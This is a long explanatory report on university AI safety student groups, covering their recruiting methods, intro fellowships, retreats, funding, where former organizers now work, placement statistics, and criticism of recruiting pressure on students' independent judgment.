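# Where organizers of university AI safety groups went, and the criticism of campus outreach

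## How campus groups recruit, and what their organizers say worked

A campus AI safety group is a student organization concerned with the risks of advanced AI, chiefly the risk that systems more capable than people will escape human control and do catastrophic harm. Its organizers, who are students or recent graduates, run discussion courses, talks and weekend retreats, and steer interested members toward research programs and jobs. People in AI safety call this work of recruiting and training newcomers "field-building", as distinct from research or policy work. Most of the evidence on how well it works comes from the organizers, who post retrospectives on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites that much of the field reads. These posts are often frank about failure, but their figures are self-reported.

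### From effective altruism clubs to separate groups

Many early groups grew out of student clubs for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good, in causes from malaria to farm animals. *AI safety university groups* (2022) counted 16 student groups with substantial AI safety activities, most of them EA clubs, and about 30 by November of that year. The EA name didn't suit the students organizers most wanted, because a typical computer science student wouldn't connect it with computers. In spring 2022, the EA club at Georgia Tech ran a course on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. About 30 of the 33 participants had no previous contact with the club.

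Oxford students launched their AI safety group in January 2022 inside an AI society instead of an EA one. They reported in *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* that outreach to people interested in AI reached a much larger technical audience than earlier outreach about EA. Their nine talks drew 24 to 73 people each, and 65 people signed up for the course. They later added a note that they no longer endorsed everything in the post and had changed their objectives.

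Open Philanthropy, the groups' main funder (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), came to a similar view. Bergal and Zabel, two of its staff, said in August 2022 that most people then working on long-term risks had come in through EA philosophy, so that route seemed natural to them. Zabel thought someone starting from the evidence about AI would be unlikely to choose it as a recruiting strategy, because people don't need a theory of ethics to want to prevent human extinction. By then the program had offered money to 47 of the 78 student organizers it had evaluated, for groups of every kind.

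Open Philanthropy puts its grants to student organizers from 2022 to early 2024 at about $5.9 million, but that sum also covers EA and other clubs, so it is hard to tell how much went to AI safety groups. An undergraduate leader could get as much as $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for the group's expenses, according to Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). The groups at Harvard and MIT were funded separately through the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a nonprofit that supports both. Three grants for the two campuses total about $2.3 million. Good Ventures' grant page *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* lists $612,470 for the MIT group in December 2023, Open Philanthropy lists $550,000 for outreach to Harvard students, and Good Ventures lists $1,170,000 for both groups in October 2024.

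In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its student program and handed most AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit about a year old that had inherited a mentorship scheme for organizers from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy said it thought as highly of the groups as before, but that organizers needed more active support than it could give. Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) announced the replacement on July 22 in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. The fellowship pairs each new organizer with an experienced one and pays the group's expenses, starting with $500. Kairos said that only selected graduate students can get a stipend for their time, so the undergraduate salaries of 2023 appear to have ended by then.

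Kairos (2026) reports that Pathfinder has since grown from 15 organizers a semester to over 100. Coefficient Giving has committed $50 million to fund all of Kairos's work, including campus groups, for two years. A new groups team will fund regional organizers and try to start groups at top universities.

*AI safety university organizing*, which pools the opinions of organizers from 13 groups, estimated around 2024 that there were about 70 AI safety groups at universities worldwide. In 2026 the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, found groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities. Its leaders, Jason Chin and Thomas Rodskog, are betting that the other schools already have capable founders who hold back because the work takes so much time and would make them "the AI safety person" on campus. The team looks for these students on LinkedIn, Discord and similar places and screens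 them in a short call. According to *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, it then helps them find co-founders and plan until they can enter Pathfinder.

Some of the schools without a group may have had one that closed. New York University and the University of Southern California are both on the initiative's list of priority schools, but the 2023 newspaper report named New York University among campuses with a group, and a Southern California student mentioned having just started one in a comment on the autumn 2022 retrospective of the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment. Groups often have trouble handing over to new organizers. In *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, an Oxford organizer describes taking the job because nobody else seemed willing to. The group had deliberately recruited people who liked research, and they considered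 research more prestigious than running a club.

### Outreach and the intro fellowship

Students usually hear of a group by email. At Georgia Tech, Yixiong and Parv ranked mailing lists targeted by degree and major above every other channel in 2024-25, including digital displays and word of mouth (*Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*). At the University of British Columbia, Lucy and Josh found that department newsletters worked best (*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*). Two club fairs there added about 100 names but took a long time and often missed the most promising students. In 2022, the Harvard and MIT organizers also asked well-placed students in advanced mathematics and computer science classes to recommend the program to their peers, preferably by direct message.

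The email generally advertises an intro fellowship, a reading and discussion course that small cohorts take over several weeks. Many groups adapt a curriculum written in 2021 by Richard Ngo, who was later a researcher at OpenAI. *AI safety university groups* counts nine universities that ran it in spring 2022. In the original format, four to six people and a facilitator met weekly for an hour and a half, after two and a half hours of reading at home.

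In autumn 2022 the Harvard and MIT groups received over 230 applications for their version and enrolled about 130 people in 13 cohorts. About 60 of them, or 46%, were still attending when the organizers wrote up the term. That figure combines the two campuses, and MIT did significantly worse. The organizers guessed that this was because they had started late there, had no office, and had fewer groups of friends taking part together, or perhaps because MIT students dislike reading groups. A policy course kept 14 of its 15 participants, though a commenter from Stanford suspected that they were already interested in the subject.

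The organizers also regretted spending so much of the term on the course. They had planned to spend more of it on programming skills and research, but they got more good applicants than they expected. Over a dozen people were putting in more than ten hours a week, and students who were already committed had little to do. At MIT, advanced meetings began only late in the term.

They credited what went well to good facilitators, all but one of whom had done research on the topic, and to a new format in which participants read on paper in the room, with food, and then discussed what they had just read. Reading in session has held up better than any of the organizers' other advice. *AI safety university organizing* reports a poll in which organizers backed it by nine votes to two. The British Columbia group did it from the start and kept its participants better than most groups. Georgia Tech assigned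 readings for home in 2025-26, found that many people skipped them, and is considering a return to reading in session.

Georgia Tech's group, the AI Safety Initiative, has published the fullest recruitment figures. In 2024-25 it received over 160 applications and ran a six-week course for 16 cohorts of six to eight students. Yixiong and Parv estimated that more than 90% of the group's organizers and engaged members had come through the course, but that fewer than 20% of participants became engaged members. The 16 cohorts held at most 128 people, so the course brought in perhaps 25 or fewer engaged members that year.

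The next year's figures come from Khire, yix and colleagues, in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, published in July 2026.

| Georgia Tech, 2025-26 | Applied | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, technical | 150 | about 58 | 39% |
| Autumn, policy | 94 | about 22 | 23% |
| Spring, technical | 88 | 68 | 77% |
| Spring, policy | 27 | 21 | 78% |

At Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, technical cohorts ended the course at about 50% of their starting size and policy cohorts at about 85%. The group now recommends starting a technical cohort with 10 to 12 people in order to finish with five or six. It reports retention only for the year as a whole, so its figures don't show whether the more selective autumn intake had better retention than the spring one. Organizers in the poll favored accepting fewer than half of applicants, again by nine to two,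 but the Georgia Tech organizers are less sure. They think selection is noisy, believe they turned away several excellent people in the autumn for lack of places, and advise running more cohorts when there are enough promising applicants to fill them.

### Conversations and retreats

Lucy and Josh are among the few who asked participants about their career plans both before and after the course. At the first session, 22 participants rated how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and averaged 3.41 on a five-point scale. At the last session, 16 answered and averaged 3.69. The median stayed at 3.5. The average may have risen without anyone changing their mind. If the six who no longer answered had started out at about 2.7, their absence alone would account for the rise. Josh had hoped that a strong argument would be enough to redirect students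 who had given their careers little thought, but he concluded that the group had at best a modest effect.

Organizers therefore emphasize personal contact. One-to-one meetings were already part of the Stanford group's 2022 plan, *The Tree of Life*, and the Georgia Tech organizers call them "probably your most underused tool." Their leaders hold about four a week with newcomers, which would be more than a hundred in an academic year. In support, they give three success stories, including one that began with a dinner and ended with the student as chief of staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. They do not record how many dinners had no lasting result. They also say that almost everyone who went on to competitive programs had shown an interest in AI safety early on, so the conversations seem to be at least as much a way of finding people as of persuading them.

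Retreats concentrate the same kind of contact into a weekend. The Harvard and MIT groups held two in autumn 2022, attended by 85 different people, including facilitators, mentors and guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere. The organizers thought the retreats were "unusually impactful", based on participants who said afterwards that they were significantly more likely to work on alignment or a related field. They had no later follow-up to confirm this.

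In *Are we cooked?*, edwardf8 (2026), a Carnegie Mellon student, describes attending the three-day retreat that the two groups held out of town in March 2026. In the first talk, an Anthropic employee asked the audience to estimate the probability of AI killing a billion people or more under various scenarios. Only one of the second day's speakers came from academia. The student talked to people that day from ten in the morning until five the next morning, argued about graduate school on the bus back, and then sat alone on the MIT campus thinking. The student still planned to go to graduate school and still preferred strict regulation, but was less suspicious of the big AI companies and now saw real reasons why people worried about AI would work there.

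### Research projects and outside programs

After the course, organizers want members to do some research, but the record is poor. The Harvard and MIT groups paired 20 students with mentors in 2022, but the program started in late October and most of the students did not get much done. At British Columbia, Lucy and Josh offered an optional project over the reading break, and nobody completed one. They then held a mini-hackathon in the week before finals, and two people came. *AI safety university organizing* says that groups running their own research had "at most mixed success", and the organizers behind it split seven to five on whether projects are a good next step.

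At Georgia Tech in 2025-26, the organizers supplied project ideas, sorted people into teams and mentored them. They expect two of the six projects to produce something publishable, and both took far longer than planned. Participants and organizers both blamed a lack of time. The organizers think the setup also selected the wrong people, because it is easy to say yes and slack off later. They then tried having course graduates choose a mentor listed by SPAR, a part-time remote research program that Kairos runs, and write a proposal in a sprint of a week or two, but no one continued with a project afterwards.

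The group's self-study cohorts did no better. Members worked through ARENA, a coding curriculum for alignment engineers, and held each other accountable. Eight people had joined by the time of the 2025 retrospective, and most planned to become full-time safety researchers. A year later, about 40 had taken part, but only two were still working with the group, and the organizers shut the cohorts down. Some of the others may have learned a good deal and gone elsewhere, so the figure mostly measures attachment to the group. The organizers think such a demanding curriculum needs close contact. British Columbia's experience fits this view. Fifteen people met there for four hours a week, with dinner and a doctoral student on hand, and few dropped out, though they got only halfway through the first chapter.

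A University of Chicago organizer defended campus research in a reply to Yixiong and Parv. The organizer argued that SPAR turns away most beginners, and that a first project at the campus group can get a talented first-year student into a safety job about a year sooner. The Georgia Tech organizers answered that fewer than 5% of the undergraduates who come to them for research are new to it. They would reserve research places for the strongest students and aim for a first publication.

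Most groups now send members on to outside programs, mainly SPAR and MATS, which is a selective mentored research program. Georgia Tech's group counted more than 15 members in paid fellowships or jobs in 2025-26. But places are limited. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expects to accept "well over 500". The Georgia Tech organizers acknowledge that people who have just finished the intro fellowship generally don't meet the requirements of MATS and similar programs, and that for them "There's no 'obvious next thing' to do."

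### Advice that changed

In 2022 the Harvard and MIT organizers were confident that a group should lead with interesting technical problems and put the ethical stakes second. Participants liked the sessions on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, best. The organizers regretted leaving these until weeks seven and eight, when many people had already quit. In 2026 the Georgia Tech group is moving in the opposite direction. Some of its guest speakers had explained their own papers to audiences who could not follow them, and the group now wants its talks and its course to spend more time on strategy and on why AI safety matters.

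The Southern California organizer had run into both problems in 2022. Members liked the coding assignments best, and many remained unconvinced that AI threatens human survival, so the organizer planned to include more argument in the next syllabus. Technical material seems good for attracting students but less good for giving them a reason to change careers. The two groups that gave the 2022 advice now take different approaches. MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA* describes a club "for people worried about human extinction due to AI", while Harvard's AI Safety Student Team still offers a technical course with research papers, described in *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*.

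Advertising has also become more direct about risk. In 2022, *AI safety university groups* suggested leaving the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of advertisements to look more mainstream. About two years later, organizers voted 9 to 0.5 that advertising should explicitly mention catastrophic risk. But they rejected, by 8 to 3.5, the proposition that outreach should be as truthful as possible even where that sounds gloomy. Lucy and Josh had advertised their group as covering every kind of AI concern, including deepfakes and bias, and found that the members worried about extinction were consistently outnumbered.

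Georgia Tech's group reversed its position on marketing to undergraduates within a year. In 2025, Yixiong and Parv planned to cut outbound marketing to them, reasoning that a good first-year student needs at least two years to become useful to industry, while a graduate student mostly needs to change topic. In the same post, though, they recommended targeting first-years, who have not settled on a career and can help run the group for longer. By July 2026 the group's advice was that "Your marketing should be everywhere", especially at the start of the year, when students join clubs. The organizers do not explain the change. Kairos, which has made a similar change, says it used to think its most promising recruits needed one to three years to contribute and now estimates five to nine months. Undergraduates took 23 of the 80 places at Georgia Tech in the autumn and 47 of the 89 in the spring.

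## Where former organizers and members now work

The Harvard and MIT retrospective from December 2022 lists seven organizers in its byline (GreaterWrong 2022, a mirror of LessWrong). At least five of them later took jobs in AI safety or in funding it, and one of the five has since left. But these organizers led two unusually large groups, so ordinary members may have fared quite differently.

### AI companies and government

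Sam Marks organized the introductory course at both campuses. As of June 2026 he leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, which works on honesty in AI models and on auditing their alignment. His MATS profile page, *Sam Marks*, also lists him in that program's summer 2022 cohort, just before the course. He was already training as a safety researcher when he began recruiting others, so his career is weak evidence of what a campus group does for a newcomer.

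Gabriel Wu, who joined the Harvard group as an undergraduate and directed it in 2024, was listed by MATS as an alignment researcher at OpenAI in August 2026. In Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024), he recalled a fellow organizer, Naomi Bashkansky, arguing that computer science students at a top university were unusually well placed to influence AI. Asya Bergal, who works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds campus groups, gives a longer account in a 2026 post. She writes that Wu received *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, as a first-year, and joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss such threats. He then attended a workshop in California and an interpretability bootcamp, and interned at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical safety research. He became director after others graduated, and several people later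 persuaded him to join OpenAI. The two accounts are compatible, but half a dozen people and programs could claim some credit for his career.

Bashkansky ran the Harvard group's weekly socials in 2022, and her LessWrong profile lists her later title as technical director. She then spent 18 months on OpenAI's safety and alignment team, according to Calcalist's *23-year-old OpenAI researcher and chess prodigy joins startup chasing AI telepathy*. She resigned on July 23, 2026, and the next day she joined Conduit, a startup trying to turn brain signals into text (the dates are from Ynet's *Chess prodigy leaves OpenAI to build startup turning thoughts directly into text*). She argues that the technology would let AI empower people instead of replacing them, which could count as AI safety work under a broad definition of the field.

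Xander Davies, who founded the Harvard group, went into government. He was on the founding team of what is now the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems, and started its team for attacking safeguards, according to *Xander Davies*, his page at OATML, the Oxford research group where he is also a doctoral student. In May 2026 he was leading the institute's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, and that it shares such findings with the companies so they can fix the problem.

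### Nonprofits, funders and field-building

The testing nonprofit METR has hired at least two former organizers. Nikola Jurković interned at METR in summer 2024 while he was deputy director of the Harvard group, according to the group itself (AISST, 2024). In August 2025 he spoke at an event for organizers, and Columbia's campus group listed him as METR staff (CAIAC, 2025). Parv Mahajan of Georgia Tech became an organizer within about a week of the dinner described earlier and then did the Astra fellowship in Berkeley. By July 2026 he was METR's chief of staff, according to Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative, not METR itself.

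Gaurav Sett, who founded the Georgia Tech group, went into policy. By April 2026 he was working on a doctorate at the RAND School of Public Policy and held a fellowship at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, according to Georgia Tech.

A Harvard student whom Bergal calls only Adam has the career that best fits the organizers' account of how a group works. He had long thought that superintelligence would be frightening, but didn't expect it in his lifetime. He joined the group's reading course, made most of his close friends there, and grew more worried as language models improved. At one of the group's retreats he met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Adam applied to MATS, spent the program at Redwood, took time off from his degree, and has worked at Redwood since. He is at least one case that supports the Harvard and MIT organizers' high opinion of retreats, for which they had no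 follow-up evidence in 2022.

Trevor Levin and Max Nadeau, who co-wrote the 2022 retrospective, both went to work for the groups' main funder, Coefficient Giving. Levin had directed governance programs at both groups, according to his forum profile (tlevin). He joined the funder in June 2023 and is now a program officer working on grants for US AI policy (Coefficient Giving's *Trevor Levin*). Nadeau was working there by August 2025, according to the Columbia group. He appears to be the "Max" in another of Bergal's sketches, who decided in high school that human-level AI was coming in his lifetime. The sketch goes on to describe a research contact, a retreat in California, a teaching job at a Redwood bootcamp and an internship, but doesn't mention the Harvard group.

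Others stayed in field-building. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who helped run the 2022 retreats, founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative that December with Levin, Davies and Alexandra Bates. The Columbia group still listed him there in August 2025. Jeremy Kintana, who used to direct the Wisconsin group, is now a generalist at Kairos and advises the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, whose two leaders also founded campus groups. Because these organizers now recruit and support other organizers, their effect on AI safety depends largely on what those organizers go on to do.

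### Surveys and placement counts

The most widely used figure on the groups' influence comes from a 2023 survey by Bergal's team. The team asked 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of safety and policy organizations, and promising people early in their careers. Each named four influences without prompting, and the team sorted the answers by hand into what Bergal calls somewhat subjective categories. University groups were the most common answer, named by 82 people (25%). The careers organization 80,000 Hours came next with 66, and 37 people named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, which helped to start the field.

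The question was open-ended, so respondents wrote their own answers instead of reacting to a list of the funder's grantees. But the category includes every kind of university group. Most campus AI safety groups were only a year or two old at the time, and many respondents already had jobs, so respondents were probably thinking mainly of EA groups. Two of the people Bergal sketches, from Oxford and the University of Queensland, came through EA groups. The Seeding Initiative still cites the survey as a reason to start AI safety groups.

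The team also could not measure what share of group members enter the field, because it surveyed people who had already entered or were close to it. The result would be 25% whether the 82 came from groups with 1,000 members in total or 20,000, but the groups' success rates would be very different.

Georgia Tech's group also publishes its size, so its figures come closer to a success rate. It counted more than 15 members placed in 2025-26, against 50 to 100 active members and more than 150 people accepted into its courses. That would be somewhere between 15% and 30% of active members, if everyone placed was still active that year. The organizers call it an outlier year. Their total mixes paid fellowships with full-time jobs, and they don't say how many there were of each. A fellowship of a few months may not lead to a career in the field. The places they list include MATS, METR, the Anthropic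 fellowship, Meta's alignment team, the Georgia House of Representatives and "many SPAR streams", which are part-time.

Kairos applied a stricter test, counting only jobs at organizations it considers committed to AI safety. In what it calls a shallow retrospective, it gathered the records of everyone who had been through its programs, had an AI agent search for those now in full-time AI safety jobs, and checked each match by hand. It found around 80 people. Checking by hand removes false matches but doesn't recover anyone the agent missed, so Kairos is probably right to call the number conservative. The count covers all of Kairos's programs, though, including SPAR, which takes hundreds of people each round from far beyond campus groups. Kairos doesn't say how many of the 80 were organizers or how many participants it searched for.

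The selective fellowships that many members enter afterwards have somewhat better records. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine such programs, including 218 from MATS. Roughly 80% still seemed to be working in AI safety. He warned that he had made the estimate quickly, with AI tools and without a formal definition of a safety job. The sample also leaves out anyone who didn't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) notes that MATS reports the same 80% for people who attended before 2025, but that MATS may place its participants better than most programs.

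This 80% figure should not be applied to campus groups, because the fellowships choose people who have already shown ability and commitment. At Georgia Tech, fewer than a fifth of course participants even became engaged members. However, Clay found that only 12.4% of the fellows had previously attended another AI safety fellowship. Campus groups may have prepared some of the others, but he did not record whether fellows had belonged to one.

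### What would have happened anyway

No campus group has published a full list of its past members and what they went on to do. The Harvard and MIT groups enrolled about 130 people in autumn 2022, but the publicly known careers are mostly those of people who taught or organized. Groups tend to report their successes, and students who lost interest and went into other fields have little reason to tell the groups what they do now.

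Membership is also loosely defined. The Harvard group credited its members with more than 24 papers and policy works in the summer of 2024. The members it named included Marks, who was by then at Anthropic, and a postdoctoral researcher whose output that summer included three papers on medical imaging. The group acknowledges that many people arrive "equipped to contribute", so its list of achievements is a poor measure of its teaching.

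Several programs can count the same person, so adding up their published totals would overstate how many people entered the field. The Harvard group, MATS and Redwood could each count Adam as a success. A Georgia Tech student who joins SPAR and then finds a job could appear in both the group's 15 and Kairos's 80.

The hardest thing to estimate is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what members did and what they would have done without the group. People who already worry about AI are more likely to join a group and more likely to look for a job in AI safety, so members would seek these jobs more often than other students even if the group had no effect. Georgia Tech's organizers noticed that their successful members had shown interest early, which fits this explanation. Kairos believes it was the main route into the field for a large fraction of its 80 people. It bases this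 on surveys before and after its courses, and on the fact that many of the 80 had dealt with no other program. It has not published the survey results or the fraction.

The table shows how many of 15 placements would be due to the groups, depending on the share of those people who would have reached similar jobs anyway. The shares are invented, since nobody has measured the real one. The last column also assumes that five of the 15 placements were fellowships that did not lead to jobs.

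| Would have got there anyway | Extra people, if all 15 stay in the field | Extra people, if 10 stay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 8 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 5 |
| 80% | 3 | 2 |

A group may also add to the field by getting people into it sooner. In the bottom row, all 15 people stay, and 12 of them would have entered the field without help. If the group got those 12 there earlier, perhaps by the year that the University of Chicago organizer claims for campus research projects, that would add 12 years of work. If careers last ten years, the three who would not have entered otherwise add another 30, for a total of 42 years, compared with the 150 that a group would claim if it took credit for all 15 careers.

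Competition for places, however, can reduce what a placement adds to the field. SPAR turns away roughly nine in ten applicants, and if a Georgia Tech student had not taken a place, someone else would have. The field then gains only the difference between the two candidates, which might be large or close to nothing. It gains all of a person's work only if the job would otherwise have stayed empty, so the value of a placement depends a good deal on how hard the job is to fill.

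### Faster careers and the shortage of generalists

Kairos has cut its estimate of how long its most promising participants take to go from program to useful work, from one to three years to five to nine months. It describes this group as perhaps the top 10% in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder, but admits that the group is hard to define precisely. It gives no figures for everyone else.

It explains the change mainly by a stronger sense of urgency, with more people dropping out of university to work on AI safety directly or leaving well-paid jobs to retrain. Someone who abandons a degree will start work sooner whether or not the training has improved, so the shorter time partly reflects how much risk participants will take. Kairos had considered moving away from students because it feared they would be ready too late to make a difference. It now cites the new estimate as a reason to commit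 further to university groups.

In 2025 Clay, who had struggled to find a next step after a fellowship for school students, argued that the field had built its training almost entirely for researchers. By his count there were more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for other kinds of work. He argued that someone who narrowly misses the standard for research might be outstanding at government work or at running an organization, but has few ways into the field. Applicants then conclude that research is the only respectable route, he wrote, and employers treat a research fellowship as proof of commitment even when they are hiring a manager. One experienced recruiter disagreed with the last point, saying that employers can teach a technical person to manage but cannot give a career manager enough technical understanding to set good priorities. That is a reasonable argument for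 hiring researchers to manage research, but a weaker one for hiring them in communications, recruitment or events.

By April 2026, two organizations that train newcomers, Kairos and the Berkeley research center Constellation, had concluded that the field's main shortage was now of generalists, meaning people who can run programs, manage staff, recruit or found organizations. They expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, and all other fellowships about 300. Drawing on their own experience and conversations with about 30 senior leaders, they reported that research openings often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings often attract zero to five, despite hundreds of applications. If they are right, a campus group that produces one good program manager may add more to the field than one that sends several more applicants to MATS.

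Running a campus group is generalist work, so these groups are well placed to produce generalists. Georgia Tech's group now gives prospective organizers a two-week trial, and finds that it reveals reliability and initiative better than an interview does. But Kairos and Constellation say that the great majority of Pathfinder's organizers still intend to become researchers. They estimate that Pathfinder and Astra together produce only five to ten field-building hires a year. They describe the usual path for a generalist as running a strong university group and then hoping for a job offer from a field-building organization.

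Bergal would go further and move people out of research. She thinks many recent hires at places such as METR, Redwood and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help lead an organization that trains others, and would do more good that way. Shlegeris replied that he didn't know how many of them had the ability, but that those who did should strongly consider it. Bergal and Kairos both have a stake in the argument, because her team funds this kind of work and Kairos runs it.

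Their response to the shortage is the Generator Residency, a three-month program in Berkeley that gives generalists mentors, office space and a budget for their own projects. The first cohort, in summer 2026, had 27 residents. The residents' projects included support for university groups, a talent directory for AI safety organizations and a workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into the field, according to Kairos and Constellation's *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. The residency aims to place most of its job-seeking residents in full-time roles within 12 months after the program ends, so its first full results are due in summer 2027. MATS has also added a track for founders and field-builders.

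## Recruiting pressure and independent judgment

Dave Banerjee ran Columbia's EA group for a year before resigning and leaving the movement. In August 2023, he posted *University EA Groups Need Fixing* on the EA Forum. He complained that students settle on AI safety without weighing it against other problems, that retreats can be manipulative, and that paying organizers may do harm. He drew on his own experience at Columbia and on conversations with organizers at other selective US universities. All of these were EA groups, so his criticisms apply to AI safety groups only where they recruit in the same way. An organizer at the University of Waterloo, in Canada, recognized none of these problems in their own group, which had no intro fellowship or paid organizers and spent its time on projects. Another student described an experience almost identical to Banerjee's at a different university.

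### Agreement without weighing

Banerjee wrote that every highly engaged EA he knew had settled on AI safety, except those who had arrived with a commitment to animal welfare or a strong background in biology. His most specific evidence comes from the last week of one intro fellowship, when he asked the cohort's five participants to name the most pressing problem. Two chose AI safety, two global health and one climate change. The two who chose AI safety had no background in AI, which he took as a sign that "something likely has gone wrong".

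Commenters found that inference weak, and their objections seem right. One wrote that two out of five is hardly groupthink, and that a better test would be whether the students could explain their reasons in their own words. Another asked whether people need training in climate science before they can prioritize climate change. Banerjee had exempted mainstream causes because they start with more credibility, but the commenter replied that this only replaces deference to EA with deference to society at large.

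Banerjee's follow-up with the students is better evidence. He pushed the two AI safety students to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three. An organizer who does this every term will end up with a group that agrees about AI, even if nobody has changed anyone's mind. Banerjee partly recognized this. He suspected that he was overestimating facilitators, and that most people who became highly engaged already held similar views. The British Columbia group's survey, in which career intentions barely changed over a course, supports the same conclusion.

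Jessica McCurdy, who led the university groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), replied that her team shared this worry, though she was not speaking for CEA as a whole. She said the team most often turned groups down because their organizers agreed with EA ideas without understanding the arguments, which suggests that the problem Banerjee described was common. To check for it, the team put counterarguments to applicants in interviews.

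The philosopher Will MacAskill, one of EA's founders, wrote that he too had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. He thought local groups were especially prone to this pressure, because it is easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. His main suggestion was that AI safety should have its own movement.

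Banerjee planned to spend the following year working out his own priorities. He graduated in December 2024, according to his forum profile, and now works in AI safety, the field he once thought students were entering too easily. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Dave Banerjee* lists SPAR, ARENA and two policy fellowships before he joined the think tank as a research associate. MATS lists him as a mentor who works on preventing extreme concentrations of power. His complaint was about how students come to prioritize AI safety, so his career doesn't refute it. Even in 2023 he allowed that AI safety might be the most important problem of our time.

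### Retreats and pay

Three months after getting involved, Banerjee flew to San Francisco for an EA conference, where he had about 30 one-to-one meetings, and went straight on to a retreat. Almost everyone there told him AI safety mattered most, and he nodded along to ideas he knew nothing about. He went home convinced, but several months later, after rereading some of EA's critics, he decided he had been duped.

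From this he inferred that retreats disable people's "epistemic immune system", because newcomers don't want to stand out by disagreeing and days full of conversation leave no time to look up counterarguments. One commenter said the description matched their own retreat almost disconcertingly well. But Banerjee later hosted a retreat himself, for new members from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and Penn. By his own account he convinced none of them to take EA seriously, and he felt he had failed. The episode is better evidence that organizers are under pressure than that retreats are persuasive.

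McCurdy called retreats "high-variance" but rejected the comparison with a disabled immune system. She said they give students time to think about big questions and introduce them to people who have acted on the answers. She often felt out of place at her first retreats but still valued them. She advised students to keep a community outside EA that would challenge them. A commenter who had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality set a stricter standard, saying that its workshops deliberately used the same intensity, but only to teach ways of thinking. The commenter never heard staff apply the techniques to AI safety, although many of them were convinced of the danger.

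AI safety workshops aren't designed to meet that standard. Kairos has taken over the Global Challenges Project, whose workshops were among those Banerjee urged his students to attend. It expected to hold six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November 2026, and considers them the best way it knows to get people already familiar with the ideas to switch to full-time work. Participants can presumably see this purpose, which makes the workshops more honest than a retreat presented as neutral, but they still have little time to check what they hear.

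Banerjee called his own pay "outrageous" but gave no figure. A commenter gave Open Philanthropy's range for US undergraduates as $45,000 to $80,000 a year for full-time work, and noted that most recipients worked 15 hours a week or less. That range equals $22.50 to $40 an hour over a 2,000-hour year. Another commenter's college paid students $9 to $10 an hour for campus jobs.

Banerjee found that being paid did not make him take the role more seriously, and he suspected the same of others. He proposed paying only students who needed the money, or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour. A fellow organizer, by contrast, reported at least doubling their hours once funded. McCurdy had worked part-time jobs in college, and being paid freed her to run her group. The three accounts are compatible if pay mainly frees up time for students who would otherwise need another job, which is a good argument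 for paying only those who need it.

Pay may also affect what organizers believe. One commenter argued that students who expect better funding for promoting AI safety may gradually come to favor it, to avoid feeling that they are promoting it for money. A student who had left another group was sure they could get CEA funding by falsely claiming to prioritize AI. This was a guess about CEA, but it shows that at least one student thought the money was for prioritizing AI. The issue matters less now that Kairos reserves stipends for selected graduate students.

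### Scripts and contact lists

One of the critics Banerjee had reread was Theo Hawking, whose *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* appeared in May 2022. Hawking had found that some EA organizers introduced the movement from prepared scripts and recorded details of conversations in a contact database without asking permission. One organizer admitted that if a series of moves could turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves. When a friend of Hawking's objected to a claim in the first session of an intro fellowship, the organizers thanked him, gave no satisfying answer, and went on to build on the claim.

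Hawking inferred that organizers were maximizing the number of committed recruits and so losing skeptics, who take longer to persuade and are better at finding mistakes. Hawking illustrated this with two invented students. Alice disputes the assumptions and is unimpressed by the response, while Bob, who secretly wants someone to tell him what to do, is deeply impressed. A commenter replied that it is just as easy to invent a skeptic who stays and a follower who leaves for another club.

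James, from the Global Challenges Project, argued instead that most organizers have only a few hours a week for the group, so they talk to people who already agree because that is easier. Either way, groups fill up with people like Bob. If Hawking is right, funders should stop rewarding head counts, but if James is right, groups need someone who can give them more time.

People who walk away rarely say why, so Hawking suggested offering them pizza in exchange for feedback. A Cambridge organizer reported that people at a nearby table at a freshers' fair overheard about ten groups of three saying they thought EA was a cult, out of some 2,000 to 3,000 visitors. That is 1% to 2%, but it counts only people who said so within earshot. The broader complaint has lasted, and *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (2026) partly blames growth-focused community building for making EA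 more ideological.

Kairos is now piloting a much larger contact database, Talent Commons, through which organizations will share information about program participants and job applicants. Kairos calls it "consent-first" and says candidates can view everything on their profiles, add to it or opt out. This largely answers the complaint about secrecy. But Kairos also wants Talent Commons to become the standard place to look for recruits, so a bad impression in one program could follow a student to the next.

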